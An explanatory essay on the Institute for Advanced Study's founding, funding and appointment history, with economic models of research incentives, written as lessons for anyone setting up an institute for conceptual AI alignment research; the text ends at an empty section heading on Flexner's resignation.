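# The Institute for Advanced Study and its model of unstructured theoretical research

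## What the Institute is and how it began

The Institute for Advanced Study is a private center for theoretical research in Princeton, New Jersey. It is near Princeton University but is not part of it. The Institute has no classes, grants no degrees and runs no laboratories, and its scholars decide what they work on. Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, founded it in 1930 with a gift of $5 million. Bamberger had made a fortune from a department store in Newark. Abraham Flexner, a reformer and fierce critic of American education, planned the Institute and became its first director. Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and John von Neumann were all professors there.

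People who set up institutes for AI alignment, a much younger subject, have a reason to study this one. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Much of the work on it is experimental. Researchers train a system, test it and try to correct what they find. Conceptual alignment researchers try to work out what the problem is and which ideas could solve it, mainly through argument and mathematics. In agent foundations, the most abstract part of conceptual research, they look for mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning, including what it means for a system to have a goal. Someone working on such a question may go years without a result, and can seldom promise a funder any output by a set date. Anyone who wants to pay for this work therefore has to decide whether to hire people for life or for a year, and whether to ask them for anything in return.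 The Institute settled on its own answers in the 1930s and has operated under them since.

### Who works there now

The Institute's faculty consists of professors who are appointed for life and have no obligation to teach. The Institute also invites scholars, called members, for limited stays of one term to a few years.

Most researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study are temporary, though Einstein stayed from 1933 until his death in 1955. According to its *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025), the Institute selects some 250 researchers each year from more than 100 institutions around the world. It has about 25 active professors, so temporary scholars outnumber permanent ones by roughly ten to one. Some members come for a single term and many for an academic year. A few stay longer, such as Giovanni Maria Tomaselli, a physicist who studies black holes and dark matter, whose membership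 runs from 2024 to 2028.

The Institute for Advanced Study tends to print active and retired professors in the same list, which makes it easy to overcount the active ones. *Space for Discovery* (2026), an Institute booklet for donors, lists 47 names under the four Schools. Six of the 13 in Historical Studies are emeriti.

The other three Schools are Mathematics, Natural Sciences and Social Science. Mathematics came first and included the physicists for decades, until Natural Sciences became a separate School in 1966. Historical Studies dates from 1949, when the Institute merged two earlier Schools, one for economics and politics and one for the humanities. Social Science followed in 1973. In July 2024 the Institute added a center for collaborative research, named after the trustee Jonathan Nelson, which gives seed money to early ideas and supports larger team projects over several years.

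The Institute charges no tuition. Its funding comes from endowment income, gifts and grants. The endowment stood at $784.7 million in 2020, and gifts and pledges came to nearly $68 million in the year to June 2025. Current donors include the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Energy. The Institute does not take on contract research, in which a client sets the question and pays for the work.

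### The medical school that Flexner talked them out of

In 1955, the Institute commissioned a history from Beatrice Stern, an economist by training. She traced the Institute's founding through drafts, letters and interviews in *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*.

Felix Fuld, Bamberger's business partner and the husband of his sister Caroline, died in January 1929. The siblings, both elderly, felt they could not carry on the business without him and sold it to Macy's. The sale closed in early September 1929, about six weeks before the stock market crash, and left them with about $11 million in cash and nearly 70,000 Macy's shares.

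The siblings then wanted to found a medical school, either in Newark or on the family estate nearby. They wanted it to give preference to Jewish staff and students because they believed that existing medical schools discriminated against Jews. In the familiar account, they planned a dental school, but that was Fuld's idea, and according to Stern the siblings did not favor it.

In December 1929 they sent two advisers, the accountant Samuel Leidesdorf and the lawyer Herbert Maass, to ask Flexner whether this was feasible. He was the obvious person to ask. In 1910 he had published a survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada, which found that only about half a dozen American schools had proper standards. He had then spent fifteen years at one of the Rockefeller foundations, where he managed nearly $50 million to improve medical education.

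Flexner told his visitors that their plan for a medical school in Newark was a poor one. He said a medical school needed a strong university around it and a good hospital under its control, and Newark could offer neither. New York's great schools were also too close to compete with. He added that a school should choose its people only by professional standards. He then asked them whether they had ever dreamed a dream. Part of a book he was writing on universities lay on his desk, and they left with a copy of the first chapter, which described what a modern university should be. They had indicated to him that about $30 million was available.

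It took three draft plans to get from there to the Institute. The first would have paid an existing university to finish converting itself into a purely graduate one. Stern thinks Flexner had in mind Johns Hopkins, where he had studied and had been pushing for this change. But the siblings were devoted to New Jersey and wanted their money to benefit it. The second draft, dated 20 January 1930, therefore proposed a new graduate university in or near Newark. The siblings apparently wrote this plan into their wills before leaving for the winter in Arizona.

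The founders came back in April less eager. The economy was sinking, and they would now commit only $5 million initially. Flexner knew how little that was, since in 1922 he had estimated that a new university with a medical school would cost about $50 million. The draft he prepared on 23 April no longer contained the word "university." It became the basis of the Institute, which they incorporated on 20 May 1930. The initial endowment of a little over $5.3 million arrived in installments of cash, shares and bonds between November 1930 and January 1932.

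The siblings founded the Institute with their own money. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Organization and Purpose* (1930) shows this in the founders' letter to their trustees, the certificate of incorporation and Flexner's opening address. The siblings also asked the trustees never to accept an outside gift whose conditions would change the Institute's basic aim. Some online accounts wrongly credit the US government, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment with designing and funding the Institute. The mistake may come from Flexner's career. He had spent years working with Rockefeller money, had written the medical survey for a Carnegie foundation (not the Endowment), and was borrowing an office at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research when the siblings' advisers found him.

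The founders also wanted the Institute to be in or near Newark. Flexner thought a small institute could not survive in a commercial city with no other center of advanced learning. A committee of trustees had him write to about forty scholars and educators for advice. Most who answered said the Institute should be close to a university, and nobody recommended Newark. In 1932 the trustees chose Princeton, some forty miles away, and decided that it counted as the vicinity of Newark.

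### What Flexner borrowed from Europe

Flexner spent six months of 1931 interviewing scholars in America and Europe. That September he sent the trustees a long confidential memorandum in which two European institutions stand out.

Flexner admired the way the fellows of All Souls College, Oxford, which has no undergraduates, lived and worked side by side. He pointed out that nobody had planned this and that it had developed over centuries because scholars were free to arrange their own lives. He concluded that a director need not organize teamwork, because people who live near each other, eat together and care about the same things will talk.

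Flexner took his way of choosing subjects from the Collège de France in Paris, which would create a chair for a new field or for a person who had unexpectedly become available. He wanted the same freedom, including the freedom to close a chair once it had served its purpose. He did not mind if the Institute ended up strong in some subjects and lacked others entirely.

At the first trustees' meeting, in October 1930, Flexner argued that German universities had long ago proved that scholars need decent pay, leisure and pleasant surroundings. He was less impressed by how Oxford and Cambridge governed themselves, because he feared that running the Institute would distract the professors and split them into factions.

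Some of the people Flexner consulted thought that so much shelter would do harm. The British historian Arnold Toynbee worried about sterility and suggested that scholars who did not have to teach should at least have to write. The American historian Charles Beard was blunter. Flexner had told him that something would happen if you brought first-rate scholars together and left them to their own devices. Beard answered that it might be "intellectual death," as it had been in many comfortable monasteries. He and Flexner argued about it all summer without agreeing.

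### The students who were in the plan

A common account of the Institute's origins, that Flexner had "no use" for students, is plainly false for 1930. The quoted phrase comes from a column in the Princeton Alumni Weekly.

In their letter to the trustees, the founders complained that America had no institution where scholars could do serious research and train postgraduates, free from the distractions of an undergraduate college. They wanted theirs to award only the Ph.D. and professional degrees of equal value. They hoped for a small number of good students, with scholarships for those who could not pay. The certificate of incorporation also lists training advanced students "for and beyond" the doctorate among the Institute's purposes. At the October meeting, Flexner said the Institute would bring together scholars "who with their pupils and assistants" would push past the present limits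 of knowledge and train successors to carry on the work. His sentence is still the official mission statement and appears at the top of the Institute's *Mission & History*.

Flexner wanted the Institute to have students. In his 1922 proposal for a new university, he had argued that relatively few people are happy and effective if they only do research. In his book on universities, he objected to research institutes because they did not train the next generation as a university did. The 1931 memorandum places the Institute between a research institute and a university, describing it as "a small university" with a little teaching and a lot of research. Flexner thought that a professor who spent an hour or two a week discussing some larger theme with a few able students would read more widely and keep a better sense of proportion. The trustees approved the memorandum in principle in January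 1932.

Stern gives two accounts of when the Institute decided to admit only students who already had doctorates, and they do not quite fit together. In her introduction she writes that Flexner decided this in April 1930, with the founders' agreement, as soon as he learned that they would not pay for a graduate university. The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research had the same policy. But the founders' letter, which provided for the Ph.D., came out in June, after this supposed decision. Elsewhere Stern writes that the ambiguity cleared up only when the Institute was preparing to open.

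The later date seems more likely for the final decision. In September 1931 Flexner was still telling the trustees that a committee ought to discuss the terms on which the Institute would confer degrees, which would be odd if he had already ruled them out. Perhaps he had privately decided in 1930 and saw no need to rule degrees out in writing. Either way, the Institute abandoned doctoral training before its work had properly begun, so the choice was not based on experience of teaching doctoral students there. In 1933–34, the first year of the School of Mathematics, the Institute had five professors and, by its own count, more than twenty visitors.

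The Institute still hosts some young researchers without doctorates, who take their degrees elsewhere. Joseph Smagorinsky, later a leading climate scientist, joined von Neumann's meteorology project in 1950 as a doctoral student. In 2024 Gianmarco Caldini came to the School of Mathematics as a visiting graduate student, with the professor Camillo De Lellis as mentor. Caldini had noticed that a footnote in an old paper referred to a forthcoming proof that nobody could find, and his landlady lived next door to William Browder, who had co-written the paper. Caldini, De Lellis and Browder then worked out a new proof together. Professors can also teach or advise students at Princeton University, but their posts don't require it.

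## Why pay scholars and ask for nothing in return

Flexner published the essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* in Harper's magazine in 1939, the year he retired as director. In it, he defended the Institute's practice of paying its professors and asking for nothing in return.

### Flexner's argument

Flexner recounts a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who meant to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him to name the world's most useful worker in science, and Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner answered that Marconi had contributed almost nothing, only a receiving device that was soon obsolete. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888, and neither cared whether the work had a use.

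Flexner's other examples are also of curiosity-driven work that later proved useful. Michael Faraday discovered how to induce an electric current, and the electrical industry followed. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked on non-Euclidean geometry but did not dare to publish it, and Einstein's theory of relativity later depended on that kind of geometry. Paul Ehrlich, as a seventeen-year-old medical student in Strasbourg, neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of colored dye. His professor asked what he was doing, heard that he was just trying things out, and left him alone. Bacteriologists later used Ehrlich's stains to tell bacteria apart, and hospitals used them to examine blood.

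From these stories Flexner argues that most discoveries that benefited people came from researchers who only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. Nobody could have foreseen which discoveries would prove useful, so an administrator cannot direct such researchers and should leave them alone. Flexner admits that this will free some harmless cranks and waste some money, but he thinks the waste is trivial next to what the world gained from bacteriology alone.

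He mixes this argument with a separate one, that a mathematical truth, like a poem or a symphony, needs no justification beyond itself. At the end of the essay he says he hopes the Institute's work will prove useful, but he refuses to defend the Institute on that ground.

Evidence about usefulness can't refute the claim that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. But a donor who accepts that claim still has to decide how to pay for knowledge. To judge whether a lifetime post will produce more pure mathematics than a five-year grant, the donor needs to know how people behave when an employer leaves them alone.

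### What the examples leave out

Flexner chose each of his examples because it ended well. They show that many great discoverers were curious, but a patron needs to know how often curious people make great discoveries. Curious researchers could make most of the great discoveries and still be less productive per head than practical ones. If nine out of ten great discoveries came from curious researchers, but 99 out of 100 researchers were curious, the practical minority would be about eleven times as productive per head. Flexner counts neither the curious people who found nothing nor the practical ones who succeeded.

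Some of Flexner's own examples don't fit the pattern. The mathematicians who developed probability theory had the practical aim of making sense of gambling. The rayon industry got its dry-spinning process because the water supply failed one day in a French factory. Louis Pasteur worked on diseased grapevines and on brewing, and drew general theory from both. Ehrlich later pursued a treatment for syphilis until he found one. Flexner concedes this, and says that practical difficulties often prompt theoretical work. He concedes more than he seems to notice, because this means outside demands can give a theorist problems to work on as well as take up time.

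The bigger gap in the argument is that scholars can work without a thought of use and still have duties, as most of Flexner's heroes did. Faraday directed the laboratory of the Royal Institution in London, lectured to the public and advised the authority that ran England's lighthouses. Gauss ran the observatory at Göttingen and chose the topic of the 1854 lecture in which his former student Bernhard Riemann set out the geometry that Einstein would use. Flexner places Hertz in a corner of Hermann von Helmholtz's laboratory in Berlin, but by the time Hertz detected electromagnetic waves he was a professor with teaching duties in Karlsruhe. Helmholtz had steered him toward Maxwell's theory years earlier with a prize question.

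Maxwell is the best example for Flexner's argument, though a mixed one. He published his 1865 paper while a professor at King's College London. He then resigned and wrote much of his treatise on his family's estate in Scotland, without a post. A few years later he went to Cambridge to set up a laboratory.

So this history is a good reason for an employer not to demand *useful* results, but a much weaker reason to stop demanding lectures, papers or signs of progress, because people who met such demands made most of these discoveries.

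Flexner had only six years of experience at the Institute to draw on when he concluded that "freedom brings not stagnation, but rather the danger of overwork." When a Harvard professor with a stipend to come to Princeton wrote to ask what his duties were, Flexner replied, "You have no duties—only opportunities." A mathematician ten years past his doctorate, who had been falling behind the literature, felt he had caught up after a year in Princeton. He had two papers in his head and expected the benefit to last five or ten years. Another professor came to work with one scholar, ended up working with three, and decided to stay through the summer. The wife of an English member asked whether everybody worked until two in the morning.

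All of these people were visitors. A visitor with a few months in Princeton and a teaching job waiting at home has a good reason to work until two in the morning that a professor with thirty years ahead lacks. Flexner's anecdotes are decent evidence for paid leave, but they provide very little evidence about permanent posts.

### When it pays to tolerate failure

Economists have since made the case for leaving researchers alone easier to check. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso asked how an employer should pay someone to try new methods when most of them fail. He began with a person working alone who must choose between a method known to work and one that might be better.

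Suppose a researcher has two periods of work, perhaps five years each, and must choose between a known method and a new idea. The known method yields 1 per period. The new idea works with probability 0.3 and then yields 3 per period. If it fails, it yields nothing in the first period, and the researcher returns to the known method for the second.

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
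| Use the known method | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Try the new idea | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 | 2.5 |

Over the two periods, trying the new idea yields a quarter more on average than ordinary work. It yields less on average in the first period, and seven times out of ten the researcher will have nothing to show by then. The gain comes in the second period, when a researcher whose idea succeeded benefits from it again and one whose idea failed can return to ordinary work.

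Ideas with a lower chance of success become worth trying when the researcher has longer to work. With these payoffs and *n* periods, an idea is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1/(2*n* + 1), which is one in three for one period, one in five for two and one in twenty-one for ten. Manso makes the same point for his own model, and adds that a team should take more risks than a lone worker, because everyone can use what one member discovers.

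If an employer pays the researcher a tenth of their output and dismisses anyone who produces nothing in the first period, the known method earns the researcher 0.2 over the two periods. The new idea earns 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.18, assuming a dismissed researcher earns nothing afterward. The threat of dismissal is enough to make a sensible person stick with the known method, although the new idea would be worth more if the employer could wait. Pay that depends only on early output has the same effect, since the known method yields more in the first period.

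In Manso's full model, each period ends in either success or failure. The employer sees the result but not whether the worker used the known method, tried the new one or did little work. The employer can set a different wage for every sequence of results, but no wage can be negative. Manso then finds the cheapest contract that will get the worker to explore.

Under that contract, the employer pays nothing for an early success, because a bonus would push the worker toward the known method, which is more likely to produce one. The employer also benefits from waiting, since the result of the second period gives more information about what the worker did in the first. The employer pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

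Sometimes the employer should pay a bonus for early failure. Suppose the known method succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a new one succeeds 75 percent of the time at first and 90 percent of the time after a first success shows that it is promising. A worker who tries the new method is 1.25 times as likely to fail in the first period (25 percent against 20), but only about 1.05 times as likely to succeed twice in a row (67.5 percent against 64). An early failure is therefore stronger evidence than two successes that the worker tried the new method. If exploring also takes enough extra effort, the cheapest way to encourage it includes a payment for failing early. The employer must combine this with a reward for later success, or the worker could collect the payment by doing nothing.

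The researcher in the smaller example could not hide so easily, because only the new idea can yield 3. Manso accepts that an employer who can recognize a big early success may want to reward it. Mathematicians can often recognize one, since a proof of a famous conjecture is hard to mistake for routine work.

Manso also finds that an employer who can't promise anything beyond a one-period contract has to pay more to get exploration, and in some cases cannot get it at any price. The threat of dismissal discourages risk as well as idling. Freedom to explore is only worth having if people abandon failed ideas, so they have to find out promptly whether an idea is failing. In the example above, a researcher who never gives up on a failed idea produces 0.9 in each period on average, or 1.8 in total, which is worse than never having tried it.

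### Where lifetime pay departs from the best contract

Manso mentions academic tenure as a way of encouraging exploration, since researchers who know they will keep their jobs are willing to try directions that will probably fail. He adds that they often get explicit rewards for long-term success.

The Institute offers the security in full, tolerating early failure as much and for as long as any employer could. But it has not always offered the late reward. The Los Angeles Times' *Scholars Nurture Einstein’s Legacy at Institute* reported in 1986 that all faculty members received the same pay, whatever their age or years of service. Harry Woolf, then the director, called it "a marvelous egalitarian system." Under this system, a professor who proved a great theorem at sixty would have earned no more than a colleague who had written nothing for twenty years.

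In Manso's model this is a poor contract. If pay is the same whatever happens and work is a burden, the worker will do as little as possible. A laboratory experiment by Manso and Florian Ederer had a similar result. People whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more than people on a fixed wage, and were more likely to find a new business strategy. They also did better than people on ordinary performance pay. But the subjects were running a simulated business and had no reason to love the work.

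If neither method requires effort or causes the worker discomfort, the worker and the employer in the model have no conflict of interest, and the employer needs no incentives. Flexner was assuming something close to this. He wrote that people without ideas would not be at home at the Institute, and that its scholars had won the right to do as they please. On his view, the Institute does not have to motivate anybody, because it hires people who would do the work anyway. Professors can also earn outside rewards, such as reputation and prizes, although studies of tenure and prizes give some reason to doubt that these keep people productive.

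The Institute depends heavily on hiring well because it has given up using pay or dismissal to limit the damage from a bad choice, as an ordinary employer can. Even a researcher who loves the work may not abandon a bad idea in time, and the most devoted may be the last to do so. An employer who asks for nothing has no regular occasion to raise the subject.

### The test on Hughes investigators

The main test of these ideas outside the laboratory is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares American biomedical scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appoints investigators for about five years at a time. It funds the person rather than a particular project, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, mostly gives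 three- to five-year grants for projects described in advance, and a grant is hard to renew if the project has gone badly.

Hughes picks people who are already doing very well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would not show the effect of the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues compared investigators whom Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary federal grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records made them plausible Hughes appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment, so that any fixed difference in talent between the groups would cancel out.

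In the preferred estimates, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Hughes investigators also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. They moved into new topics more often, too.

On their own, the extra flops are weak evidence of greater risk-taking, though Azoulay and colleagues read them as a sign of it. Flops rose by about as much as total output, as they would if these scientists had simply published more of everything. The near doubling of the most-cited papers, together with the change of topics, is stronger evidence.

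The findings call for caution for other reasons too. Hughes did not choose its investigators at random, and its reviewers may have spotted promise that does not appear in a publication record. Hughes investigators also got more money and prestige than the comparison group, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of those advantages from the effects of the longer and more forgiving terms. The Hughes group had fewer than a hundred people. One of the three economists was also testing his own theory, although the flaws this might lead a reader to look for are the ones already mentioned.

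Even if the result is taken at face value, it concerns researchers working under very different conditions from those at the Institute. Hughes investigators stay at their universities, where they run laboratories full of students and junior researchers, and every few years they face a review that can end their funding. This is close to Manso's recommendation of patience early on and serious judgment later. A donor could fairly cite the study to support replacing three-year grants with longer ones, but not to support dropping the review, because everyone in both groups faced one.

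### What a permanent post costs

Manso's finding about promises explains why permanent posts usually need an endowment. A funder who decides each year what to support can hardly promise a salary for the next thirty. An institution that owns its capital can, as long as it spends only a small part each year. That part is called the draw rate, and it sets the number of posts:

**permanent posts = endowment × draw rate ÷ yearly cost per post**

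In the 1930s the main uncertainty was the cost. Einstein suggested a salary of $3,000 a year. Flexner was dismayed, because he could not recruit leading American scholars for that little and could not imagine paying them more than Einstein. He raised the figure to $10,000. When the Institute hired another mathematician at $15,000, it raised Einstein's salary to match. Assuming an annual draw of 5 percent, the founders' first $5 million would have produced $250,000 a year, enough for 83 salaries of $3,000 or 16 of $15,000.

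The salaries of the first five professors could not have exceeded about $75,000, so most of the income was left for pensions, visitors, administration and the Schools that Flexner still wanted to open. Princeton University also helped by lending the Institute space in Fine Hall, the university's mathematics building, according to a 1933 report in the Princeton Alumni Weekly.

By 1939 the Institute had $3 million more, according to TIME's *Education*. Flexner's essay of the same year names sixteen scholars on the faculty. At the same 5 percent, $8 million would have produced $400,000, or $25,000 for each of the sixteen. That income also had to cover the Institute's other expenses, so it had far less room in its budget than in 1933.

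The sums are now much larger. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*, the endowment stood at $1,262.7 million on 30 June 2025. The budgeted draw rate for that year was 4.84 percent, which would give about $61.1 million. (The actual rate came out at 5.12 percent.)

The Institute's accounts do not give a figure for each professor's pay, but they allow some rough bounds. The number of posts depends heavily on what one counts as part of the cost:

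| What the yearly cost includes | Cost per professor | Posts the endowment could fund |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits in the four Schools | $0.8 million | 76 |
| Everything the four Schools spend | $1.8 million | 33 |
| Everything the Institute spends | $3.7 million | 16 |

These costs assume about 25 active professors. The $0.8 million overstates a professor's own pay and benefits because it includes assistants and other staff. So the endowment could in principle cover pay and benefits alone for more than 76 professors, about three times the current number. The Institute spends the difference on a community around the professors. In the year to June 2025, the Schools paid $13.9 million in stipends, nearly as much as the $14.7 million they paid in salaries. Administration cost $29 million, and housing and dining cost another $11.5 million.

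The last row of the table shows that the endowment paid for only about two-thirds of the year's $92.7 million in spending. The proportion was almost the same in 1986, when the Los Angeles Times put it at 65 percent of a $13 million budget. Donors have also restricted nearly two-thirds of the endowment, which consists of about 140 separate funds, so the trustees could not use all of it for professorships.

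The capital needed for one permanent post is its yearly cost divided by the draw rate. A post that costs $0.8 million a year needs about $16.6 million at a draw rate of 4.84 percent. Including the post's share of everything else the Schools spend raises this to nearly $38 million. The same calculation would apply to a permanent institute for AI alignment, though its salaries and overheads could be quite different.

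The Institute cannot raise its draw rate much without making its promise harder to keep. In the year to June 2025 the endowment earned about 7.4 percent. After the draw and before new gifts, it grew by 2.2 percent, slightly less than US consumer prices. Gifts of $46 million made up the shortfall and supplied most of the growth. An institution that wants to keep the same number of professors forever, at salaries that rise faster than prices, needs either higher returns or continued gifts.

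It also needs a margin for bad years, because it cannot dismiss a professor when the market falls. The Institute's margin is wide. At the 2025 draw rate, salaries and benefits in the Schools would use up the entire draw only if the endowment shrank to about $416 million, a third of its present size. Long before that, the Institute would have to cut its other spending, including stipends for members, whose appointments are for fixed terms.

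## How permanent professors are chosen

The Institute does not use pay or dismissal to correct a bad choice of professor, so the choice matters a great deal. Appointments can last for decades; the physicist Freeman Dyson held his post for 41 years and the mathematician Atle Selberg for 36.

With 25 posts and an average stay of thirty years, the Institute would fill less than one vacancy a year. If one appointment in five were a mistake, the wrong people would on average hold five posts.

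Universities usually limit this risk by hiring a young scholar for several years before deciding on tenure. Suppose the Institute hired 100 people over time, 20 of them by mistake, and a five-year trial caught 15 of the 20. If everyone who stayed served 30 years, the 80 good scholars would serve 2,400 years in total. The mistaken hires would serve 225 years, 75 for the 15 who left and 150 for the five who stayed. They would account for about 9 percent of all the years served, compared with 20 percent without a trial. But a trial would also give scholars a reason to pick safe work, as in Manso's model.

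George Birkhoff, a Harvard mathematician, advised Flexner in 1931 that most of the mathematicians should be talented young people on fixed terms, and that the Institute should keep only the exceptional ones. Oswald Veblen of Princeton University preferred a larger permanent group, with three people in each of three age bands. He thought Johns Hopkins had declined partly because most of its departments each depended on one person. Flexner ended up closer to Veblen's plan, and the first professors served no trial period.

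### The first five professors

Flexner knew no mathematics, so he asked people who did. They ranked two Europeans above everyone else, Hermann Weyl of Göttingen and Oxford's G. H. Hardy, and considered Birkhoff the best American. Steve Batterson, a mathematician who has written a book about the early faculty, describes the search in the Institute's *Opening Day, October 2, 1933*.

Flexner wanted an American to lead the School, and early in 1932 he offered Birkhoff $20,000 a year, more than any academic had ever earned. Birkhoff twice accepted and then changed his mind, and he stayed at Harvard. Flexner then turned to Veblen, who had been trying for years to start a mathematical institute. In June 1932 Veblen and Einstein agreed to come.

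| Professor | Age when the trustees approved | Main earlier work | Who pressed for the appointment | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 53 | Relativity | Flexner | $15,000 |
| Oswald Veblen | 52 | Geometry and topology | Flexner, once Birkhoff had refused | $15,000 |
| James Alexander | 44 | Topology | Veblen | $10,000 |
| John von Neumann | 29 | Set theory and the mathematics of quantum physics | Veblen | $10,000 |
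| Hermann Weyl | 47 | Geometry, group theory and mathematical physics | Flexner and Veblen | $15,000 |

(Topology is the study of the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching.)

Veblen approached the people he wanted without waiting for permission. Flexner had already taken Veblen from Princeton University and did not want to take anyone else, but Veblen asked Alexander to join, a Princeton professor who was his close friend and former student. Another Princeton topologist, Solomon Lefschetz, also wanted the post, so Flexner let the university choose which of the two to keep, and it kept Lefschetz. The Institute next took von Neumann, who spent half of each year at Princeton. According to Stern, the university's trustees were so angry that Bamberger and his advisers secretly promised to take no more of its professors.

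Von Neumann was appointed because Weyl had withdrawn. On 9 January 1933 Flexner told von Neumann by letter that the Institute would not appoint him. Two days later Weyl, who had been accepting and declining by telegram, cabled that he wanted to stay in Germany. By the end of the month von Neumann, the youngest of the five, had the vacant place. Some online accounts wrongly say that Weyl insisted on von Neumann's appointment as a condition of his own.

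Veblen's approach worked in mathematics, even though he brought in friends and acted before Flexner did, because he was choosing from a group whose quality other mathematicians would have confirmed. In 1932 he sent Flexner a long list of prospects and reported that he and Weyl agreed on most of them. The younger candidates included Kurt Gödel and Hassler Whitney, whom the Institute made professors some twenty years later.

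Weyl and Veblen disagreed more about subjects than about people. Weyl thought the School needed an algebraist, while Veblen pointed out that the university already had a very good one. Veblen had also told Flexner not to worry about losing a first choice, because most fields had others just as good, so Flexner could lose Birkhoff without ruining the School.

By 1934 he wanted a more regular procedure, in which the School's professors would formally recommend a candidate before the trustees decided. All the mathematicians backed Marston Morse of Harvard. Only Einstein disagreed. He did not know Morse's work and thought the next post should go to a theoretical physicist.

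Einstein's colleagues were less reliable judges of physics. Many people in Princeton thought his search for a unified field theory, which would describe gravity and electromagnetism together, was a mistake. In February 1937 he asked the School for $600 to keep Leopold Infeld, a physicist working with him, for another year. His colleagues said they could not afford it. In April they found they had $2,200 to spare and gave none of it to Infeld, who supported himself by writing a popular history of physics with Einstein.

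### Candidates who could not stay in Europe

Einstein had declined a professorship that Princeton University offered him in 1925. By 1932 he was ready to leave Germany for at least half of each year, but still expected to spend the rest near Berlin. The California Institute of Technology would have given him a permanent post but didn't have the money. The Nazis took power before he started work in Princeton, and he never returned to Germany.

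Weyl's case shows the effect of persecution more clearly. He held the most prestigious chair in mathematics at Göttingen, and his wife was content there. Inflation had wiped out his savings, so the money attracted him, but he turned the Institute down in January 1933. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January. Weyl's wife was Jewish, which put their children in danger, and by the summer he was asking whether he could still join the Institute. The founders were reluctant, since von Neumann now had his place. They agreed in September, and the trustees kept the appointment secret until Weyl could get his family out of Germany.

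Birkhoff, who had a good job in a safe country, refused an offer of $20,000, while Weyl accepted $15,000 after his country became dangerous for his family. An institute recruiting in ordinary times should expect more refusals like Birkhoff's.

Persecution also helped bring in von Neumann, whose half-year post in Germany ended in 1933. The School of Humanistic Studies gained the art historian Erwin Panofsky and the archaeologist Ernst Herzfeld, who had both lost their posts in Germany. But Veblen and Alexander were not refugees. Veblen got a 50 percent raise. Alexander got only what the university's best research chair would have paid him, so he presumably came for the freedom and the colleagues. The Institute could probably have built a good School of Mathematics without Hitler, but recruiting Europeans of this rank in a single year would have been much harder.

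### The economics school

The School of Economics and Politics went badly from the start. Most of what follows comes from Stern's unflattering, unpublished history. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director when she finished it in 1964, thought it accurate but worried about the many people in it who were still alive.

Flexner asked economists for advice, and several suggested Jacob Viner of the University of Chicago. Joseph Schumpeter, one of Europe's leading economists, thought Viner was the best of the American academics. Others agreed, as did Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who became a trustee in 1933.

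By early 1931 Flexner had narrowed his search for a first professor to Viner and Birkhoff, according to the Institute for Advanced Study. He decided to begin with mathematics, and Stern judged that by 1932 he was not seriously considering Viner. Flexner wanted economics to become a science, much as medicine had. Viner sympathized with an older school that treated it as a kind of social philosophy, and said it should not pretend to be scientific. Flexner had no opinions to set against the experts' in mathematics, but he did in economics, where he preferred advisers who shared his views.

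Flexner's leading candidate was Walter Stewart, who had advised central bankers in New York and London and now chaired a Wall Street investment firm. Stewart joined the trustees in 1933. Flexner had asked him to run the new School and left the offer open for years, while also relying on him as his chief adviser on whom to hire.

The first appointment went to David Mitrany, a political scientist and a friend of Flexner's since 1928. Flexner was not ready to open the School, but Yale had made Mitrany an offer and Harvard was looking for money to keep him. The historian Edward Earle came next. He was seriously ill with tuberculosis, and the trustees put him on half pay while he recovered. Earle had an excellent reputation, and Flexner's loyalty to him was admirable, but Earle could not start work in Princeton until the autumn of 1937.

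Stewart advised Flexner to take on young economists for three to five years and see how they did, arguing that most experienced economists had already committed to a school of thought. In 1934 Flexner became interested in Jacob Marschak, an economist at Oxford who later became one of the leading mathematical economists in America. The Institute had no economist to read Marschak's papers, so von Neumann read them, after rejecting several other candidates because their mathematics was weak.

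Frankfurter objected that being good at mathematics did not make someone a good economist. He also said that until the School had a faculty, all the trustees shared responsibility for choosing its first members. Flexner thought that he should investigate and nominate candidates, and that the trustees could only approve or reject them. A new School has no professors to elect its first one. Flexner had dealt with this in mathematics by relying on outsiders, but in economics he didn't trust the outsiders' choice.

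He dropped Marschak when Winfield Riefler, a former student of Stewart's at the Federal Reserve Board, became available. Riefler, a capable economist, wrote that economics lacked any "central core of accepted verifiable generalizations" like those of other major disciplines, and that economists disagreed even on basic questions.

The new colleagues soon proved his point. Riefler wanted to study finance with a statistical staff and a budget of about $100,000 a year. Mitrany wanted to synthesize the social sciences with biology, psychology and philosophy. Earle concentrated on American foreign policy, although Flexner urged him to approach it through economics. Flexner also passed on to Mitrany a suggestion that the whole group give up statistics for six months.

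Part of the trouble was that Riefler's program never got its budget, because Bamberger was annoyed at the cost of the Institute's land and refused to add to the endowment beyond existing commitments. Riefler ended up spending half of each week on research for another organization. Mitrany had warned that the School would achieve little unless its members started with some shared outlook, and he was right, since the three would have had no common plan even with more money.

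### Flexner's resignation

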